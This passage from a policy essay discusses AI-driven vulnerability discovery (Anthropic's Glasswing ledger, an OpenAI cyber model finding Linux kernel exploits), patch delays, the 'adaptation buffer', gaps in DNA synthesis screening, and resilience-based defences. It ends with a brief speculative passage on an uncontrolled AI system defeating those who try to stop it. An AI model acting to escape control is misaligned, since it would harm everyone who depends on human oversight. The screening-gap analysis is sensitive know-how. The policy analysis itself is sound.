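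The results look worse in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's public ledger for its open-source scan listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes by 2 November. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

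That ratio makes the project look less effective than it was. Many of the findings are candidates that people still have to check, and the ledger doesn't cover what partners fixed in their own products. It probably also misses some other fixes, since maintainers don't always announce them. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. But progress has been slow, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

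In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its figures. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale, so restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claimed. AISI's tests suggest that defenders had a larger head start against whole attacks, since no earlier model had completed the attack on AISI's simulated network.

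Large software companies are fixing far more flaws than before. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), Microsoft fixed at most 206 flaws a month in the first half of 2026, then 622 in July and 1,411 in October. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that Microsoft credits advances in AI for the increase. Neither article attributes the increase specifically to Mythos Preview, so the increase is better evidence that AI helps defenders than that early access to the model does.

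OpenAI also staged access to GPT-6 Astra, restricting its most powerful cyber features when it began releasing the model in September 2026. The clearest published example of OpenAI using a restricted model involves an unreleased one that it describes only as "cyber-focused". According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI used it in October to search the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The search produced 948 working attacks, at a cost of about $1,279 each, that would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. OpenAI is reporting the flaws and submitting fixes, starting with the most critical.

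During the ten days of the scan, other contributors fixed more than 100 flaws of the same kind. At 100 every ten days, fixing 948 would take about three months. The same scan could serve attackers as well as defenders, because a list of flaws to repair is also a list of ways to break in. Anyone who later gets a similar model could make their own list for about $1.2 million, or develop a few individual attacks for much less.

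### From a fix to a protected computer

A fix protects people only after they install it. In October 2026 the Linux developers repaired a flaw, reported by an Anthropic employee, that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely without logging in. The repair changed four lines of code, but on 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, were still working on their own updates. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature reachable from the internet, and saw signs that others were already searching for them. Hackaday had not yet seen large-scale attacks.

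Publishing a fix can increase the danger to people who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) says Google has found at least one operation that turns new fixes into working attacks without human help. Yet exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a Moody's finding cited in a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026).

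Defenders are trying to close that gap. The following week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the US government gave its agencies three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. The OpenSSH team now plans to release new versions more often, because other researchers keep rediscovering flaws that AI tools have already found. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, lets some customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished reviewing them. That saves time, but a bad fix could disable a hospital's computers just as an attack could.

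Defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first and the rest later. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had appeared on the US government's list of flaws attackers were known to have used. Attackers may be using others unnoticed, and automation will probably let them use more. Still, an organisation that installed the right few hundred fixes within days would be much safer than one that installed every fix after three months.

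### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's 2025 argument starts from the falling cost of any fixed AI capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

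AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. Suppose defences against a new hacking capability take nine months to build and install. If defenders start when the closed model appears, attackers would have the capability two to five months before the defences are in place. The next table shows what would shorten that gap.

| Change | Shortfall if open models follow in 4 months | Shortfall if they follow in 7 months |
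|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 2 months |
| Defenders start 2 months before the closed model appears | 3 months | none |
| Open release comes 3 months later | 2 months | none |
| The work takes 6 months instead of 9 | 2 months | none |
| Earlier start and faster work together | none | none |

Better forecasting lets defenders start earlier. Developers can test models during training and warn defenders, who need to know what is coming but don't necessarily need the model. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Toner also supports limited measures that delay the spread of a capability, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private, but she objects to trying to prevent access indefinitely.

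The shortfall is more dangerous for some threats than for others. In the earlier example with eight expected catastrophes a year, the chance of getting through five unprotected months without one is about 4 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent at 0.08 a year. Partial protection also helps, but it helps less when attackers can choose their targets. If hospitals upgraded at a steady rate over the nine months, 44 per cent would be ready after four months, and criminals could look for the other 56 per cent. It would make sense to start with the hospitals where an attack would do the most harm.

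If the lag for Mythos Preview was four to seven months, it ended between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that this range might not apply to such a large jump in capability, so the lag may not be over. Either way, the ledger suggests that seven months wasn't enough to fix most of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software.

### Checking orders for DNA

In biology, defenders can also use a physical bottleneck. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs a company to manufacture the DNA. Under a screening scheme, the company checks whether the order matches something dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. If something seems wrong, the company asks questions or refuses the order. This intrudes very little on privacy, since the company already has to know what the customer ordered, and nobody needs to read the customer's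 conversations with an AI model.

Screening also becomes more useful as AI improves. A better model could have helped many novices in the laboratory trial choose the right DNA, but a company that screens its orders could still have refused to fill a dangerous one.

The United States has no general law requiring DNA screening. The new American policy covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover other buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, describe a January 2026 bill that would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and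 Innovation Act* calls screening a stopgap while the government develops something more comprehensive.

Companies need to change what they look for, too. Many systems compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, so they may miss a sequence that does the same harm but looks different. AI tools that design new genomes make this weakness more serious. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that from 13 October the federal standard would require companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that deadline, the government hadn't issued the promised guidance on how to do it.

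Gaps in coverage matter more here than for an ordinary safety rule, because an attacker can try several companies. If every company catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders, a person who tries one has a 5 per cent chance of success. Someone who tries ten has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one order filled, if the companies' checks are independent and they don't share information about refusals. If even one company doesn't screen at all, the attacker only needs to find it. Companies could close much of this gap by reporting refusals to one another or to the police.

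*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could reach abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers might have to screen to sell in the United States. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand also have initiatives. But a supplier that doesn't want American customers could ignore all of them, and screening wouldn't stop somebody who owned a machine for making DNA. Screening therefore seems likely to stop many novices, but less likely to stop a well-funded group like Aum Shinrikyo.

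### Defences that don't depend on secrecy

Vitalik Buterin, who prefers a universal off-switch for AI to selective controls, has also called for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on tools that people can use without a central authority deciding who is trustworthy. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and provide access to them.

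The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, prefer resilience to nonproliferation (preventing a capability from spreading). They worry that a society that relies on keeping models in a few hands will be poorly prepared when one of them leaks. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation is also demanding, since for nuclear weapons it took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient for AI that people can run on their own hardware.

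Biology shows why general defences are so valuable. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen, so an attacker could respond by making another. If designing each new pathogen cost $100,000 and each vaccine cost $1 billion, defenders who relied on vaccines alone would have to spend 10,000 times as much as attackers. Masks and filtered air work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine.

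Such defences can stop an outbreak without being perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks, filters and isolation prevent 70 per cent of infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average and the outbreak shrinks. At 60 per cent, each case leads to 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. Early detection helps either way. If cases double every five days, noticing the outbreak 15 days sooner means dealing with an eighth as many.

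AI can also help with detection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a* (2025) proposes systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual, from fraudulent payments to malicious DNA designs. This too is monitoring, but a bank that watches its own network learns much less about the public than a government that watches everyone's computers. The difference would shrink if the government collected what all the banks, hospitals and employers recorded.

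Resilience has its own political difficulties. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A stockpile of masks is expensive and useless until an outbreak, so governments are tempted to let it run down. But unlike universal monitoring, resilience is something one country can begin alone. A country with filtered air and secure hospitals is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, and these measures also help protect it against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals.

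### When adaptation fails

The strongest objection is that some attacks might stay easy while defence stays difficult or impossible. The adaptation buffer then only postpones the problem. A rate of 0.08 catastrophes a year is tolerable for a five-month gap, but over a century it leaves about a 0.03 per cent chance of survival. Society also adapts partly by learning from failures, which it can do after thefts and power cuts but not after a disaster that destroys it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may become permanent before institutions can respond.

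Toner accepts that her strategy might not always work. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't be optimistic about society's chances. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

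For hacking, the evidence mostly supports adaptation. A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, defenders can test their own systems before attackers do, and people can restore many of the computers they lose. The main weakness is equipment that nobody updates. Help Net Security reports, for instance, that SonicWall is urging customers to replace an old generation of its firewalls immediately. It is still worth delaying the release of hacking models while defenders catch up, but the worst plausible losses don't justify monitoring every computer.

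Engineered pandemics are harder to defend against. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models did not clearly improve novices' success, which suggests that there is still time to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that the warning had already come and preparation should begin. But DNA screening has large gaps, and a single release could kill millions before a vaccine was ready. This supports keeping the most dangerous biological knowledge out of open-weight models for now, since nobody can withdraw it once the weights are released. The danger may not last, though, because good enough air filtering and protective equipment might make even a new pathogen containable.

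If one uncontrolled AI system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, better hospitals and software wouldn't be enough. Some remedies that Bernardi and colleagues propose for loss of control, such as government agencies removing harmful AI systems from power, assume that people can still carry them out. No incident so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, shows that any existing system could do so much damage. Someone who expects such a system has good reason to want containment, but it would have to begin before anyone built the system, at the data centres capable of training it, because searching private computers afterwards would probably be too late.
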